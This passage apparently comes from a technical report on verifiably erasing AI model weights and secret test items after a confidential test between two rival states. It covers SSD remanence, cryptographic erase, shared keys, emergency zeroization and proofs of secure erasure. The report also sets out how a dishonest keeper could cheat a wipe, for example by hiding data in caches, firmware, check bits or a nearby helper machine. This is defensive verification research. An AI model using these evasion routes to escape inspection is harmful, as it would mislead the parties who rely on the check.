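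Drives also contain more flash than their labels state, because the controller needs empty blocks to work with. The controller also retires blocks that wear out. The computer can't address the spare or retired blocks, so its software can't overwrite them. In 2011, Wei, Grupp and colleagues published the first systematic measurements of the data left on such drives, in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*. The drives they tested had 6% to 25% more flash than advertised. For the 30 TB of flash in the worked example, that would be an extra 1.8 to 7.5 TB, enough for up to seven copies of the weights.

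The controller makes further copies of data when it consolidates half-empty blocks. The researchers saved 1,000 small files on a drive, took the drive apart and found as many as 16 old copies of some files. The device they built to read the chips cost $1,000, and they estimated that a simpler one would cost as little as $200.

To test an erasure method, researchers filled a drive with short numbered patterns, applied the method, then dismantled the drive and searched its chips for the patterns.

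| Method | What survived |
|---|---|
| Drive's built-in erase command | Four of the seven drives they could check erased reliably |
| Overwriting the whole drive | Usually nothing after two passes, but about 1% of one drive survived 20 |
| Overwriting single files | In the worst run of each method, 4% to 76% of the contents |
| Overwriting free space 100 times | 79% to 87% of the deleted data on one drive |
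| Exposure to a strong magnetic field | Everything, on all seven chips tested |

One drive reported a successful erasure, but all its data remained and its file system still opened normally. Two others failed to erase unless their firmware had just been reset, though they reported the failure correctly. If 1% of the flash in the worked example were left unerased, that 300 GB could hold 15,000 copies of the test set.

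These drives are now at least 15 years old. None of the twelve that the researchers collected supported a command, then still in draft, that erases every block containing user data, including blocks the user can't address. Drives commonly have such a command today, so the old failure rates may not apply to newer drives. But Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody should trust an erase command before testing that particular implementation, and this advice still holds. The two states can repeat the experiment on spare drives of the same model with the same firmware. They would find ordinary bugs, but not firmware that a supplier had altered only on the drives used in the AI test.

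### The current standards

The main American reference is the second revision of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (September 2025), which covers how an organisation should manage sanitization. For techniques other than cryptographic erase, which makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying its key, it refers readers to IEEE 2883 (an engineering standard for sanitizing storage), National Security Agency (NSA) specifications, or another standard the organisation has approved.

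The July 2025 draft, by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), defines three levels of sanitization. *Clearing* a drive replaces the data in every location the user can address, which stops someone from recovering the data through the drive's normal interface. *Purging* it makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, while leaving the drive potentially reusable. *Destroying* it gives the same protection but leaves the drive unable to store data. The draft assumes that a nation state has such laboratory techniques, so drives from a confidential test need purging or destruction. Chandramouli and Hibbard also advise against overwriting a drive many times with special patterns, an old practice that adds very little protection.

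The draft separates verification from validation. Verification means checking that the technique ran properly, normally from the tool's completion status, any error messages and the health of the drive. Reading back samples of the drive is unnecessary unless the organisation requires it. Validation means deciding whether the result is good enough for data of that sensitivity. If it is not, the organisation repeats the process with another technique or moves to a stronger level. Someone then completes a certificate with the serial number, the method, the tool and the names of those responsible.

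These methods work for an owner who wants the data gone, because the organisation that accepts the remaining risk is also the one a leak would harm. After a confidential test, the keeper may run the erasure while its rival bears the risk. A completion message from the keeper's drive is weak evidence, and a certificate adds only the keeper's signature to the claim. The keeper may control the drive's firmware, and one drive in the 2011 tests falsely reported completion without any known malice.

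The two states can use the standard erasure commands and terms, but they need a stronger method to verify each other's erasure, such as filling the drive with data that the other side chooses. This is slow for large drives. The US delegation may also have to follow different rules, because NIST's guidelines don't apply to national security systems without special approval.

### How cryptographic erase works

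Many drives encrypt everything they store. Erasing such a drive takes four steps, of which the first three happen long before anyone wants to erase it:

1. The drive generates a random key, typically 128 or 256 bits long, before it stores any data.
2. The controller encrypts everything it writes to the flash and decrypts everything it reads back.
3. The drive may encrypt this key with another one, for example a key derived from the user's password. Engineers call this wrapping.
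4. On command, the controller destroys the data key or the key that wraps it.

Destroying the encryption key leaves the ciphertext on the drive, including in spare and retired blocks, but nobody can read it. The drive therefore only has to erase every copy of the key, rather than every old copy of the data. Wei and colleagues timed the command that does this on one drive at less than a second.

According to Chandramouli and Hibbard, an organisation should not rely on destroying the key if sensitive data was stored on the drive before encryption was turned on, or if nobody knows whether it was. The drive must also be able to sanitize the place where it stores the key, and no usable copy of the key may remain in a backup. The key generator matters as much as the cipher, because if a faulty generator can produce only 2⁴⁰ different keys (about a trillion), an ordinary data centre can try them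 all quickly, however long the keys are.

The draft lists questions to ask the manufacturer and gives sample answers for an imaginary drive. This drive keeps its device logs after the erasure. If it detects a defect where it stores a key, it tries to rewrite that location, then continues and can still report success. An honest manufacturer might find this reasonable, but it could leave a rival with a readable copy of the key.

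In 2019 the Dutch researchers Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel reported that they had bypassed the encryption on several popular drives from Crucial and Samsung. On some of them, the data key did not depend on the password at all, so an attacker who modified the firmware could read the data without the password. One Samsung model wrapped (encrypted) the data key when the user set a password, but an older, unprotected copy of the key could survive elsewhere in the flash. Microsoft's disk encryption had relied on the drive's own encryption where it was available, but later that year Microsoft made software encryption the default. Under the draft NIST guidelines, buyers should now ask what happens to earlier copies of a key when the drive wraps it again. These flaws are in the past, but buyers still depend largely on the manufacturer's answer.

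Dismantling a drive doesn't show whether its key was destroyed either, because the chips hold ciphertext in both cases. Wei and colleagues describe a remedy called SAFE, short for "Scramble and Finally Erase" (Wei and Swanson 2012, *Challenges in Reliably Sanitizing Solid State Disks*). The drive destroys its key and then erases every flash block, so an inspector can take the drive apart and check that the blocks are blank. This would give two rival states a fast erasure followed by a slower one that they could check on a random sample of drives, though they would lose the drives in the sample.

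### Keys for two states that distrust each other

A state that relies on a self-encrypting drive has to trust the drive to destroy its own key. The two states can avoid this by keeping the keys out of the drives, which NIST now accepts under some conditions.

Each state generates its own key at home, encrypts its secret there and brings a storage server holding only the ciphertext to the test site. It carries the key separately in a security module, a small tamper-resistant computer that stores keys and uses them to encrypt and decrypt. After the test, the model state destroys the key to the weights, and the testing state destroys the key to the test items. This fits the NIST guidelines, which assume that whoever erases the data owns it and wants it gone. Neither state needs a backup of its key, because it still has the original data at home. A flawed key generator would harm only the state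 that chose it.

The module should decrypt the data itself and never release the key to the clusters. If a rigged cluster received the 32-byte key to the weights, it could hide the key almost anywhere, and its owner could later decrypt any copy of the ciphertext. A cluster that received only the decrypted weights would have to hide a terabyte of data to keep them. At 1 GB per second, a module would take about 17 minutes to decrypt the weights, which is acceptable once per test, and 0.02 seconds to decrypt the 20 MB of test items. Commercial modules designed to handle small keys may be much slower, so the states might need purpose-built ones.

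The model state will worry about connecting a foreign module to clusters that hold its weights. A one-way optical link, with a transmitter at the module and only a receiver at the clusters, can carry test items to the clusters without letting weights reach the module. The testing state's storage server must also connect to the clusters only through this link.

The testing state can also release its items in batches. If the module sends 50 at a time and the clusters overwrite each batch before the next arrives, a sudden seizure exposes about 1% of the test set. This doesn't help against a cluster rigged to save every batch.

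Some data belongs to both states, such as the logs of the test, which may contain fragments of both secrets. For these, each module can supply a random 256-bit half, *K*ₘ from the model state and *K*ₜ from the testing state. The logging device combines them bit by bit:

*K* = *K*ₘ ⊕ *K*ₜ,

where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Anyone who has only one half knows nothing about *K*, because every possible key remains equally likely. Reading the logs therefore requires both states, and either can make them permanently unreadable by destroying its half. The logging device must hold *K* while it works, so it should be simple enough for both sides to inspect beforehand.

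In a dispute, this arrangement would let a state that cheated destroy its half to hide the evidence. The agreement should set a date before which neither state may destroy its half except in an emergency, and treat early destruction as grounds for repeating the test.

None of these arrangements protects the decrypted weights and test items inside the clusters. These are in HBM and DRAM, and the operators have to overwrite them there before the power-down.

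### What a witness can confirm about zeroization

Engineers call the destruction of keys inside a device zeroization. NIST refers readers to ISO/IEC 19790, the international standard for cryptographic modules, for how to do it. The July draft gives the examples of overwriting the key with zeros, ones or random data. A module that stores its key in flash has to erase the whole block because, as with any flash, it can't simply overwrite the key. A better choice is a module that keeps the key in SRAM powered by a small battery, so that losing power also destroys the key. SRAM can retain an imprint, but a key that spends only a few days in one module should leave little trace.

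A witness can confirm that the module in the room has the right serial number and intact seals, that someone gave the command, and that the module signalled completion. The witness can also test the module by having it encrypt a random number of the witness's choosing before the command. Afterwards, the module should be unable to decrypt the result.

This shows only that the module no longer uses the key. The module could have hidden a copy and stopped responding, or its owner could have written the key down weeks earlier. The space argument that works for large secrets fails here because keys are so small. Ruling out a hidden 32-byte key in the worked example's server would require verifying all but less than one part in a trillion of its memory. Watching the other side zeroize a key therefore gives a state little assurance if that key could unlock the state's own secret. Under the arrangement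 above, neither state has to rely on this, since each destroys the key, or the half of a key, that protects its own data.

### Ciphertext that a rival keeps for decades

After a seizure or a failed withdrawal, a rival may hold encrypted drives indefinitely, but it won't be able to decrypt them by trying every key. A computer testing a billion billion keys a second would need about eleven trillion years to try all 128-bit keys, and a 256-bit key is far stronger. Even a large quantum computer using the best known general method would need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit key.

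The greater dangers are that a copy of the key turns up later, that the key generator is flawed, or that someone discovers a mathematical weakness in the cipher. A future quantum computer could also break the most widely used methods for sending keys over a network, so the two states should avoid those methods and have couriers carry the modules.

Chandramouli and Hibbard list how long data will stay sensitive as one factor in deciding how to sanitize it. Weights may need to stay secret for only a few years, but the most dangerous test items may need protection for longer than anyone can predict a cipher's strength.

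The test set is small enough for a stronger method, the one-time pad. The testing state generates 20 MB of truly random data, combines it with the 20 MB of test items using the same ⊕ operation, and never encrypts anything else with it. If the pad stays secret until the testing state destroys it, no future computer can recover the items, because every possible text of that length fits the ciphertext equally well. The module has to store and erase 20 MB instead of 32 bytes, but erasing that much ordinary memory still takes only a moment. A pad for the weights would have to be a terabyte long, so its owner would again have to erase a whole drive.

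### The American aircraft on Hainan

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The damaged EP-3E landed on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people and a large amount of secret equipment on board. China held the crew for 11 days and later returned the aircraft in pieces. In a censored report released in 2003, Navy investigators called it "highly probable" that China had obtained classified material, according to CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets*.

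A much more detailed review, the U.S. Navy and NSA's *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment*, dates from July 2001. It draws on interviews with the whole crew, an examination of the recovered aircraft and re-enactments of how the crew had tried to destroy material. The US government has not officially released the review, but it was leaked, and The Intercept published it with *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017).

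| Material | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 encryption devices | Zeroized them | Investigators judged the keys unrecoverable |
| Printed keys and codebooks | Threw out about 95%, tore up the rest by hand | China kept some of the pieces |
| Three laptops for radar signals | Hit them with an axe and threw two out | One drive probably destroyed, but a laptop with a readable drive stayed on board |
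| Three computers for intercepted communications | Hit one with an axe, threw one on the floor, stowed one undamaged | All stayed on board |
| Built-in receivers | Smashed screens and controls | The most important parts survived |

The crew had about 40 minutes between the collision and the landing, and about 20 after the pilot decided to land, according to The Intercept. The Navy investigation released in 2003 called this very little time, while the leaked review concluded that it was enough to throw out everything sensitive. The investigators may have differed over how much to expect of people who had just survived a 14,000-foot fall. Only one crew member had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. They had no shredder, and their axe was a blunt hatchet about 40 centimetres long. Someone used a metal box of secret keys as a hammer until it burst and scattered the keys.

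They also prepared for the wrong emergency, because many of the crew thought they were about to land in the sea. The squadron's plan allowed secrets to sink with the aircraft in deep water, so the officer in charge of the communications equipment decided not to throw it out. Nobody corrected this decision, because most people in the cabin never heard that the aircraft was heading for an airfield.

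Zeroization worked much better than the axe. Investigators rated the damage from the lost encryption equipment as low and the damage to tactical intelligence gathering as medium. The U.S. Navy and NSA attribute the difference to design, because engineers expect an enemy to capture encryption devices eventually and so make secrecy depend on keys that change daily. The review calls zeroization "100 percent effective", but the NSA was judging equipment it was responsible for, long before the recent experiments on SRAM imprints. Changing the keys daily would have kept any imprint faint.

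The printed keys were the weak point. The crew carried almost a month's supply that they didn't need for the flight. The unit had access to electronic devices that could hold the keys and zeroize them quickly, but nobody had brought any. The United States replaced all but one of the exposed keys within 15 hours. The remaining key, which authenticated GPS signals for 250,000 users, took 11 days to replace.

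Replacing a key protects only later messages. The investigators warned that if China had recorded encrypted messages from 31 March and 1 April, it might still read them with the reconstructed keys. Similarly, a rival that had copied encrypted weights or test items from a confidential test and obtained the key could decrypt them even after the key was replaced.

### When there are only minutes left

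A confidential test could end suddenly if soldiers enter the building, a government orders its delegation home or a diplomatic crisis makes staying unsafe. If the clusters are in the model state's data centre, the test items are most at risk, since the testing state's people may have to leave everything behind. At a neutral site, both the test items and the model are at risk.

The times below assume that the machine is running and that the operators have prepared the software in advance.

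| Action | Approximate time | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroize the modules | Less than 1 second | Everything encrypted on the drives |
| Overwrite the HBM at 1 TB per second per accelerator | Less than 1 second | Data the accelerators are using |
| Overwrite 2 TB of DRAM at 100 GB per second | 20 seconds | Caches and test items in main memory |
| Cut the power and wait | Seconds to minutes for most DRAM, unknown for HBM | Whatever the overwriting missed in memory |
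| Overwrite 30 TB of flash at 10 GB per second | 50 minutes | Unencrypted drives, except spare and retired blocks |

Destroying the encryption keys is the only method that is reliably fast enough for drives in an emergency. Any unencrypted data on a drive when the emergency begins will probably still be there when the rival arrives. Staff should therefore zeroize the modules that hold the keys and start overwriting memory. They should cut the power only when the overwriting finishes, or immediately if someone is about to take control of the machine.

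Each delegation should have the right to zeroize its own module at any time without asking permission. A false alarm does little harm, because both states still have their originals at home and can encrypt them again under new keys, and staff who know this have no reason to hesitate. A state whose model was doing badly might fake an emergency to stop the test, so the agreement should require any interrupted test to be run again.

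The testing state's people may not be able to reach the button, so its module should also zeroize itself if someone opens it, if its battery fails or if no authorised person confirms within, say, 15 minutes that all is well. The last rule will sometimes interrupt a test because someone is late, but that is better than leaving a working key with a rival.

Overwriting the clusters is harder to guarantee because the model state controls its own cluster and could disable the emergency program, leaving the current batch of test items in memory. The testing state can limit this loss by keeping batches small and stopping the supply of new items as soon as anything looks wrong.

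The delegations should rehearse the procedure in the actual room, with the lights off and with the person in charge absent. They should zeroize the modules first in every kind of emergency, so that nobody has to identify the emergency before acting.

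## Proving to the other state that memory has been overwritten

When a test ends on schedule, the operators have time to overwrite the memory before they cut the power. But if the state keeping the hardware wants to retain the other state's secret, it can run a program that changes nothing and still reports a complete wipe, so its own report is worthless as evidence.

To get better evidence, the other state can either rely on features the manufacturer built into the chips to clear memory and report on their condition, or test the machine itself.

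### What the manufacturer can vouch for

NVIDIA's recent accelerators can clear their own memory when they run in confidential-computing mode. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out how by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100, which belongs to the same generation as the H200. When a program frees memory, the driver writes commands to overwrite it with zeros and signs them with a secret key. A security processor on the accelerator checks the signature, carries out the commands and signals that it has finished.

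The signature stops anyone who controls the server from altering the commands. The completion signal has no such protection, because the security processor can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it. Someone who controls the server could therefore alter the signal to make an unfinished wipe look finished. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA, which may have since changed the design.

The other feature is attestation, which *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch that a distant party can trace back to the manufacturer. The H100's report contains 64 records, each with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of an item such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A checking program compares these with reference values from NVIDIA. NVIDIA says that on servers with eight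 H100s or H200s, the measurements also cover the switches that connect the accelerators.

Attestation measurements do not cover the contents of the accelerator's memory, which are too large and changeable to compare with a reference value. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* also describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. A valid report therefore shows that a genuine accelerator started with approved firmware, but not whether anyone cleared its memory after the test. The two states could get stronger evidence by starting an attested program that only overwrites the memory and then signs a statement that it has done so.

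Both states would still have to trust NVIDIA. The company designs the chip, burns the signing key into it, writes the closed firmware, publishes the reference values and runs a service that checks the reports. Cankaya doubts that rival states will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments or their own. If China's test items ran on American accelerators in the United States, an American company's signature would do little to reassure China. If the United States were the testing state, it might find the signature more convincing, but China could then have the accelerators. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's security model does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the HBM.

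Parts outside the server raise the same difficulty. NVIDIA provides a command that erases the drive inside its InfiniBand network switches and destroys the drive's encryption key, but the only evidence that it worked comes from the switch.

### Leaving no room for the secret

A proof of secure erasure requires no trust in the manufacturer or in the software on the machine. The checking state sends as much random data as the memory can hold, then asks for it back. A machine that returns all of it must have stored all of it and overwritten everything else, because no software can fit both a terabyte of random data and a test set into a terabyte of memory.

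The data has to be random so that the keeper can't compress it. Overwriting with zeros would prove nothing, since a one-line program can return zero for every location while the memory holds something else.

In the simplest version, the checking state sends everything, waits until the last byte has arrived and only then asks for all of it back. This is enough if nobody helps the machine, as Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, notes. A keeper who sets aside *b* bits for a secret has to guess the data that no longer fits, and succeeds with probability at most

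2⁻ᵇ.

Anyone who hides even ten bits has only about a one in a thousand chance of escaping detection. A 4 KB test item has about 32,000 bits, so anyone hiding a whole item has no realistic chance.

The computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik introduced proofs of secure erasure in 2010 as a way to clear malware from small devices before installing new software. In their protocol, the device sends back a short keyed hash of everything in its memory instead of all the data. The key is the last bits the device receives, so it can't start calculating the hash until they arrive, and by then it needs to have stored the rest. Perito and Tsudik argued informally that this is secure but did not give a full proof.

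### Labels that are slow to rebuild

Receiving a message as large as its memory is a burden for a sensor with a slow radio. In 2011 Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs proposed sending only a short random seed, from which the device calculates the data that fills its memory. The seed also lets the device's keeper cheat by discarding part of that data and recalculating it on request. The checking state therefore needs data that is slow to recalculate, and has to time the answers.

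The filling consists of labels, one for each location in memory. The device calculates them by following a graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows that never lead back to where they started. The label of point *n* is

*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n* ‖ *L*(*p*₁) ‖ … ‖ *L*(*p*ₖ)),

where *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the points with arrows leading into *n*, ‖ means joining data end to end, and *H* is a hash function that depends on the seed. For a point with no incoming arrows, *L*(*n*) = *H*(*n*). Nobody can calculate a label without first having the labels that lead into it.

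A simple chain, in which each label depends only on the previous one, would not prove that the memory had been overwritten, because a keeper could store only every thousandth label and free 99.9% of the memory. Rebuilding any missing label would then take at most 999 hashes, which a processor that computes 40 million hashes a second could finish within 25 microseconds.

Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, designed a graph that prevents this. Suppose the device is meant to end up with *m* labels in memory, but the keeper stores only *s* labels from anywhere in the graph. Whichever labels it chooses, at least *m* − *s* of the required labels still lie at the end of a path of at least γ hashes. Computer scientists call such a graph depth-robust. The keeper has to calculate the hashes along a path in order, so extra processors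 do not speed up the calculation.

Let *q* be the number of hashes the keeper can compute within the time limit. As long as

*q* < γ,

the keeper can't rebuild those labels in time. A random challenge asks for one of them with probability at least (*m* − *s*)/*m*, which is the fraction of memory the keeper has diverted to something else. If that fraction is *f*, the keeper survives *r* challenges with probability at most

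(1 − *f*)ʳ.

Bursuc and colleagues give the example of 6 KB of malware in a device with 100 KB of memory. After 112 challenges, the malware's chance of escaping detection is 0.94¹¹², or about one in a thousand.

The graph also lets the device calculate each label in the place where that label will be stored, so the calculation needs little extra memory. This matters because any working space the program used would not be wiped.

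### How the protocols compare

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports tests of seven protocols on three microcontrollers, the small processors found in household devices. The table shows five of the protocols erasing 8 KB on the fastest microcontroller over a Bluetooth link. One of the five, by Karvelas and Kiayias (2014), calculates its labels faster than the 2011 protocol but can prove the erasure of only a small part of the memory.

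| Protocol | Sent to the device | Share of memory erased | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik, 2010 | Data as large as the memory | All, by an informal argument | 23.2 s |
| Dziembowski and colleagues, 2011 | A short seed | All | 1.9 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias, 2014 | A short seed | 1/32 | 1.3 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | Data as large as the memory | 90%, with 71 challenges | 29.7 s |
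| Bursuc and colleagues, graph | A short seed | 90%, with 71 challenges | 8.7 s |

No protocol was best under all conditions. The protocols that send random data were among the fastest on the other two microcontrollers, which used a simpler radio module. Link speed mattered more than Gil-Pons and colleagues had expected from earlier work.

The ranking does not apply to a server with more than a hundred million times as much memory. The 2011 protocol does well in the table, but its workload grows with the square of the memory size. For a single H200's memory, it would need on the order of 10¹⁹ hashes, which would take a processor core thousands of years. The 90% figure is also much too low for a test set that occupies less than a thousandth of a percent of the machine. The finding about link speed still matters because AI servers have very fast network connections.

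The protocols also differ in how they deal with outside help. Until 2019, they all assumed that the device was isolated. Perito and Tsudik relied on jamming the radios of nearby devices, but Trujillo-Rasua points out that attackers can get around jamming and that it may be illegal on some frequencies. Trujillo-Rasua instead assumed only that any helper is beyond a minimum distance, so that an answer relayed from there arrives too late. He also proved that some such limit is unavoidable, since no protocol works if the helper may be right beside the checking device. Bursuc and colleagues then produced the first protocols that both allow distant helpers and have a calculated probability of cheating.

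### Experiments on H200 hardware

The engineering company Amodo Design tried the graph method on a server with H200 accelerators, in the 2026 experiments that samdorey reports. The engineers first calculated how long it would take to fill 130 GiB, roughly the memory of one H200, with a single large graph. There is room for about 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes, but the device would have to compute 9.1 trillion. Nearly all of them are scaffolding, meaning intermediate labels that the device needs only briefly. At the measured rate of 40.9 million hashes per second, the fill would take

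9.1 × 10¹² / (40.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 222,000 seconds,

or about 61 hours.

Splitting the memory into pieces, each with its own small graph, makes filling the memory much faster. The scaffolding per stored label grows roughly with the square of log₂ *m*, where *m* is the number of labels in a graph. Going from 4.4 billion labels (log₂ *m* ≈ 32) to 65,536 (log₂ *m* = 16) cuts the work per label to about a quarter. Many processor cores can also fill different pieces at the same time.

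The pieces can't be too small, because in this graph γ equals the number of labels that each piece stores. The engineers assumed a time limit of one millisecond, which gives

*q* = 40.9 × 10⁶ × 0.001 = 40,900.

γ has to be a power of two, so the test for main memory used the next one up, 65,536. The test for the accelerators used a different hash function and a γ of 32,768. The main-memory function runs well on processors and the other on accelerators, which makes it harder for one kind of chip to cheat on behalf of the other.

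From these tests, Amodo estimated that wiping the HBM and main memory of a GB200 tray (a newer NVIDIA server unit) would take 43 minutes. Wiping 15 TB of drives as well could bring the total to more than 24 hours. In the tests, a 1 TB drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second slowed sharply after writing about 12 GiB and averaged 160 MiB per second.

These estimates are uncertain because Amodo scaled them up from other hardware and timed the fill but not the challenges. It also had to correct its first results, which did not fully apply the rule that only hard-to-rebuild labels count. The gap between 40,900 and 65,536 is also narrow. A keeper whose hardware computed successive hashes 1.6 times as fast could rebuild a discarded label in time, and a government could have a special chip made to do this. An honest machine can read its memory in about 100 nanoseconds, so the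 checking state could probably shorten the limit to a tenth of a millisecond. With the same graph, the keeper would then need hardware 16 times as fast.

### How many challenges are enough

The formula (1 − *f*)ʳ shows how much harder the test items are to protect than the weights. Catching a keeper with 95% probability takes about 3/*f* challenges. The table applies this to the 1.13 TB of HBM in the worked example, at one millisecond per challenge.

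| Hidden data | Size | Challenges for 95% detection | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1 TB | 2 | 2 milliseconds |
| 1% of the weights | 10 GB | 340 | 0.3 seconds |
| Data the size of the expected residue | 1 GiB | 3,200 | 3 seconds |
| The whole test set | 20 MB | 170,000 | 3 minutes |
| One test item | 4 KB | 850 million | 10 days |

Cankaya uses the same formula for auditing what a data centre has been running, where 3,000 checks give 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. That many checks can be far too few to verify a wipe, because 0.1% of the example server's HBM is 1.13 GB, enough to hold 56 copies of the test set.

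More challenges also mean more work for the checking state, which has to calculate the correct answers. If each piece has 32,768 labels, or about 1 MB, the HBM holds roughly 1.1 million pieces. The checking state can skip any piece it doesn't challenge, but 170,000 random challenges fall in about 15% of the pieces, so it would need to do about 15% of the server's calculation, in advance or during the wipe.

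The verifying state must require another wipe after any wrong answer, even if a hardware fault could explain it. Ten wrong answers out of 170,000 would be consistent with 66 MB of hidden data, enough to hold more than three copies of the test set.

The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than the simple formula suggests. Bursuc and colleagues prove the formula, apart from a negligible term, for a keeper who calculates only valid labels and never guesses. For a keeper who may do anything, their proof replaces the label length of *w* bits with

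*w*₀ = *w* − log₂ *m* − log₂ *q*.

With Amodo's figures for main memory, the 256 bits shrink to about 225, so the theorem gives no assurance against a keeper who hides less than about 12% of the memory. This gap may come from the method of proof rather than a workable attack, but a testing state worried about 20 MB should not treat the graph protocol as proven at that scale.

### Help from another machine

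A time limit of one millisecond stops a keeper from rebuilding labels but is much too long to stop it from fetching them from another machine. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a helper up to 100 km away could receive a challenge and return the answer in time, and a second server in the same room could do so easily.

The checking state could set a much tighter time limit. According to Cankaya, reading local memory takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server over a fast network takes one to two microseconds. Carefully tuned equipment should be able to measure the difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this over a data-centre network. His alternative is to physically disconnect the machine.

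A guarded site makes this practical. The two sides unplug every cable, including the one to the management controller, except the power supply and the link to the checking device. They also watch for radio signals, as they did during the test. They then trace the remaining link by eye from end to end to confirm which machine is answering. The protocols exchange no identities, and Bursuc and colleagues assume that the checking state can identify the machine some other way, such as by visual inspection.

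The keeper can still move data around inside a disconnected machine. If the operators wipe the main memory first and the drives second, the keeper can move the secret to the drives and then back. A fast drive can respond within a few microseconds, so a one-millisecond limit would not reveal this. The operators therefore have to fill all the memory in the machine, including the drives, and keep it full until the last check is over. The same applies to servers that remain connected to one another.

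### Memory that the proof does not reach

The proof can't cover the part of memory that holds the wiping program. This residue is expected to be up to 1 GiB, and the accelerator drivers still have to fit into it. Moving the program and repeating the wipe doesn't help, because the keeper can move the hidden data too. The caches add to the residue because software can't fill them location by location. Eight accelerators with 50 MB of cache each could hold 20 copies of the test set. More challenges can't reveal data hidden in these places, so checking the rest of the memory down to the last 4 KB doesn't by itself protect the test items.

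Firmware chips and the spare areas of flash drives are harder to deal with because they keep their contents without power. A machine can pass every challenge while a firmware chip still holds a complete test set. Cankaya lists the leftover capacity in flash as an open question.

A proof of secure erasure also assumes that the checking state knows how much memory there is. If the keeper has more than the inventory lists, it can fill the declared memory honestly and hide data in the rest. The rest includes memory that normally serves another purpose, such as the check bits in error-correcting memory. There is typically one check bit for every eight bits of data, which adds up to 250 GB in a server with 2 TB of main memory. Ordinary hardware updates the check bits whenever it overwrites the data, but a keeper that had altered the memory controller might store secrets in them instead. The only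 defence is to inspect the controller or its spares before the test.

Bursuc and colleagues and Gil-Pons and colleagues both designed their protocols to clear malware, which they distinguish from permanently destroying data. A successful proof shows that the memory held the new data at the time of the check, but it can't rule out physical traces of the old data, such as imprints in SRAM. Malware can't run from such traces, but a forensic laboratory might still read a secret from them. Guarding the hardware doesn't remove this risk, because any traces are still there when the hardware leaves.

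### Wiping the example server

At a guarded, disconnected site, the two states may not need the graph, because they could fill the memory with random data sent from outside the device. Amodo chose to calculate the filling on the device because it was planning for whole racks, and sending 500 TB over a 400-gigabit-per-second link would take two to three hours. The example server has only 3.13 TB of HBM and main memory, which the same link could fill in about a minute. Sending random data also removes the race between *q* and γ, because a keeper who never receives a seed cannot recalculate the data.

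The checking device can generate the 3.13 TB stream from a secret 32-byte key with a standard cipher, then generate it again to check the result, so it doesn't have to store the stream.

| Method | Amount | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send random data to HBM and main memory | 3.13 TB | 50 GB per second | 1 minute |
| Send it over a slower link | 3.13 TB | 1 GB per second | 52 minutes |
| Calculate labels on the server | 3.13 TB | Amodo's GB200 estimate | About 80 minutes |
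| Fill the flash one drive at a time | 30 TB | 160 MiB per second | 50 hours |
| Fill eight drives at once | 30 TB | 160 MiB per second each | 6 hours |

The third figure is based on the assumptions that a GB200 tray has about 1.7 TB of HBM and main memory and that the time grows in proportion to the amount of memory. The flash times are based on Amodo's single drive. Data-centre drives may be considerably faster, and the 50-minute estimate for an emergency overwrite was based on the assumption that they are. The two states can avoid the wait for flash by removing the drives before the test.

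If the server, which has held both states' secrets, returned all 3.13 TB, the model state would worry that the testing state's device might carry away the weights among the random data. Perito and Tsudik's keyed hash avoids this. The two sides could divide the memory into 1 GB blocks and have the server return a 32-byte hash for each, about 100 KB in total. A faulty memory cell would then cause the check to fail for one block instead of for the whole memory.

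The wipe could go as follows:

1. The two sides disconnect the machine and trace the remaining link. The keeper starts a minimal wiping program of its own choice.
2. The state whose secret is at risk sends random data until every reachable location is full.
3. After the last byte has arrived, the checking device sends a new random key. The server uses it to compute the hashes and returns them.
4. If a block fails, the operators refill it and check every block again with another new key. If it fails repeatedly, they treat the part as unwiped.
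5. With the memory still full, both sides watch as the operators cut the power, and the 24-hour wait begins.

If a third party will keep the machine, each state has to act as the checker in turn.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this procedure on an AI server, so the two states should rehearse it on a spare one. They could hide a harmless 20 MB file in the residue and another in a firmware chip. The machine would still pass, which would show both delegations that the procedure can miss data hidden in those places.

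After a successful check, the operators need to cut the power before restarting the machine. At that point, any secret still in HBM or main memory has to fit in the small part that the wiping program occupied, and the contents of that part begin to fade when the power goes off. If the operators restarted the machine first, the keeper could copy the secret back into the newly freed memory. Firmware chips keep their contents without power, so the operators still have to rewrite or remove them.

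## Destroying equipment while both states watch

Some parts may still hold secrets after a successful wipe, such as firmware chips that nobody can fully rewrite and drives with spare areas that no software can reach. The two states can destroy these parts together. Destruction also removes evidence of earlier tampering, so if the keeper swapped a drive the night before, nobody can tell from the fragments. The states therefore have to do most of the work, including checking that the parts are the original ones, before they destroy anything.

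### The procedure

The parts arrive from joint custody under seals that both sides have checked. Each side brings at least one specialist who stands close enough to see every part go in to be destroyed.

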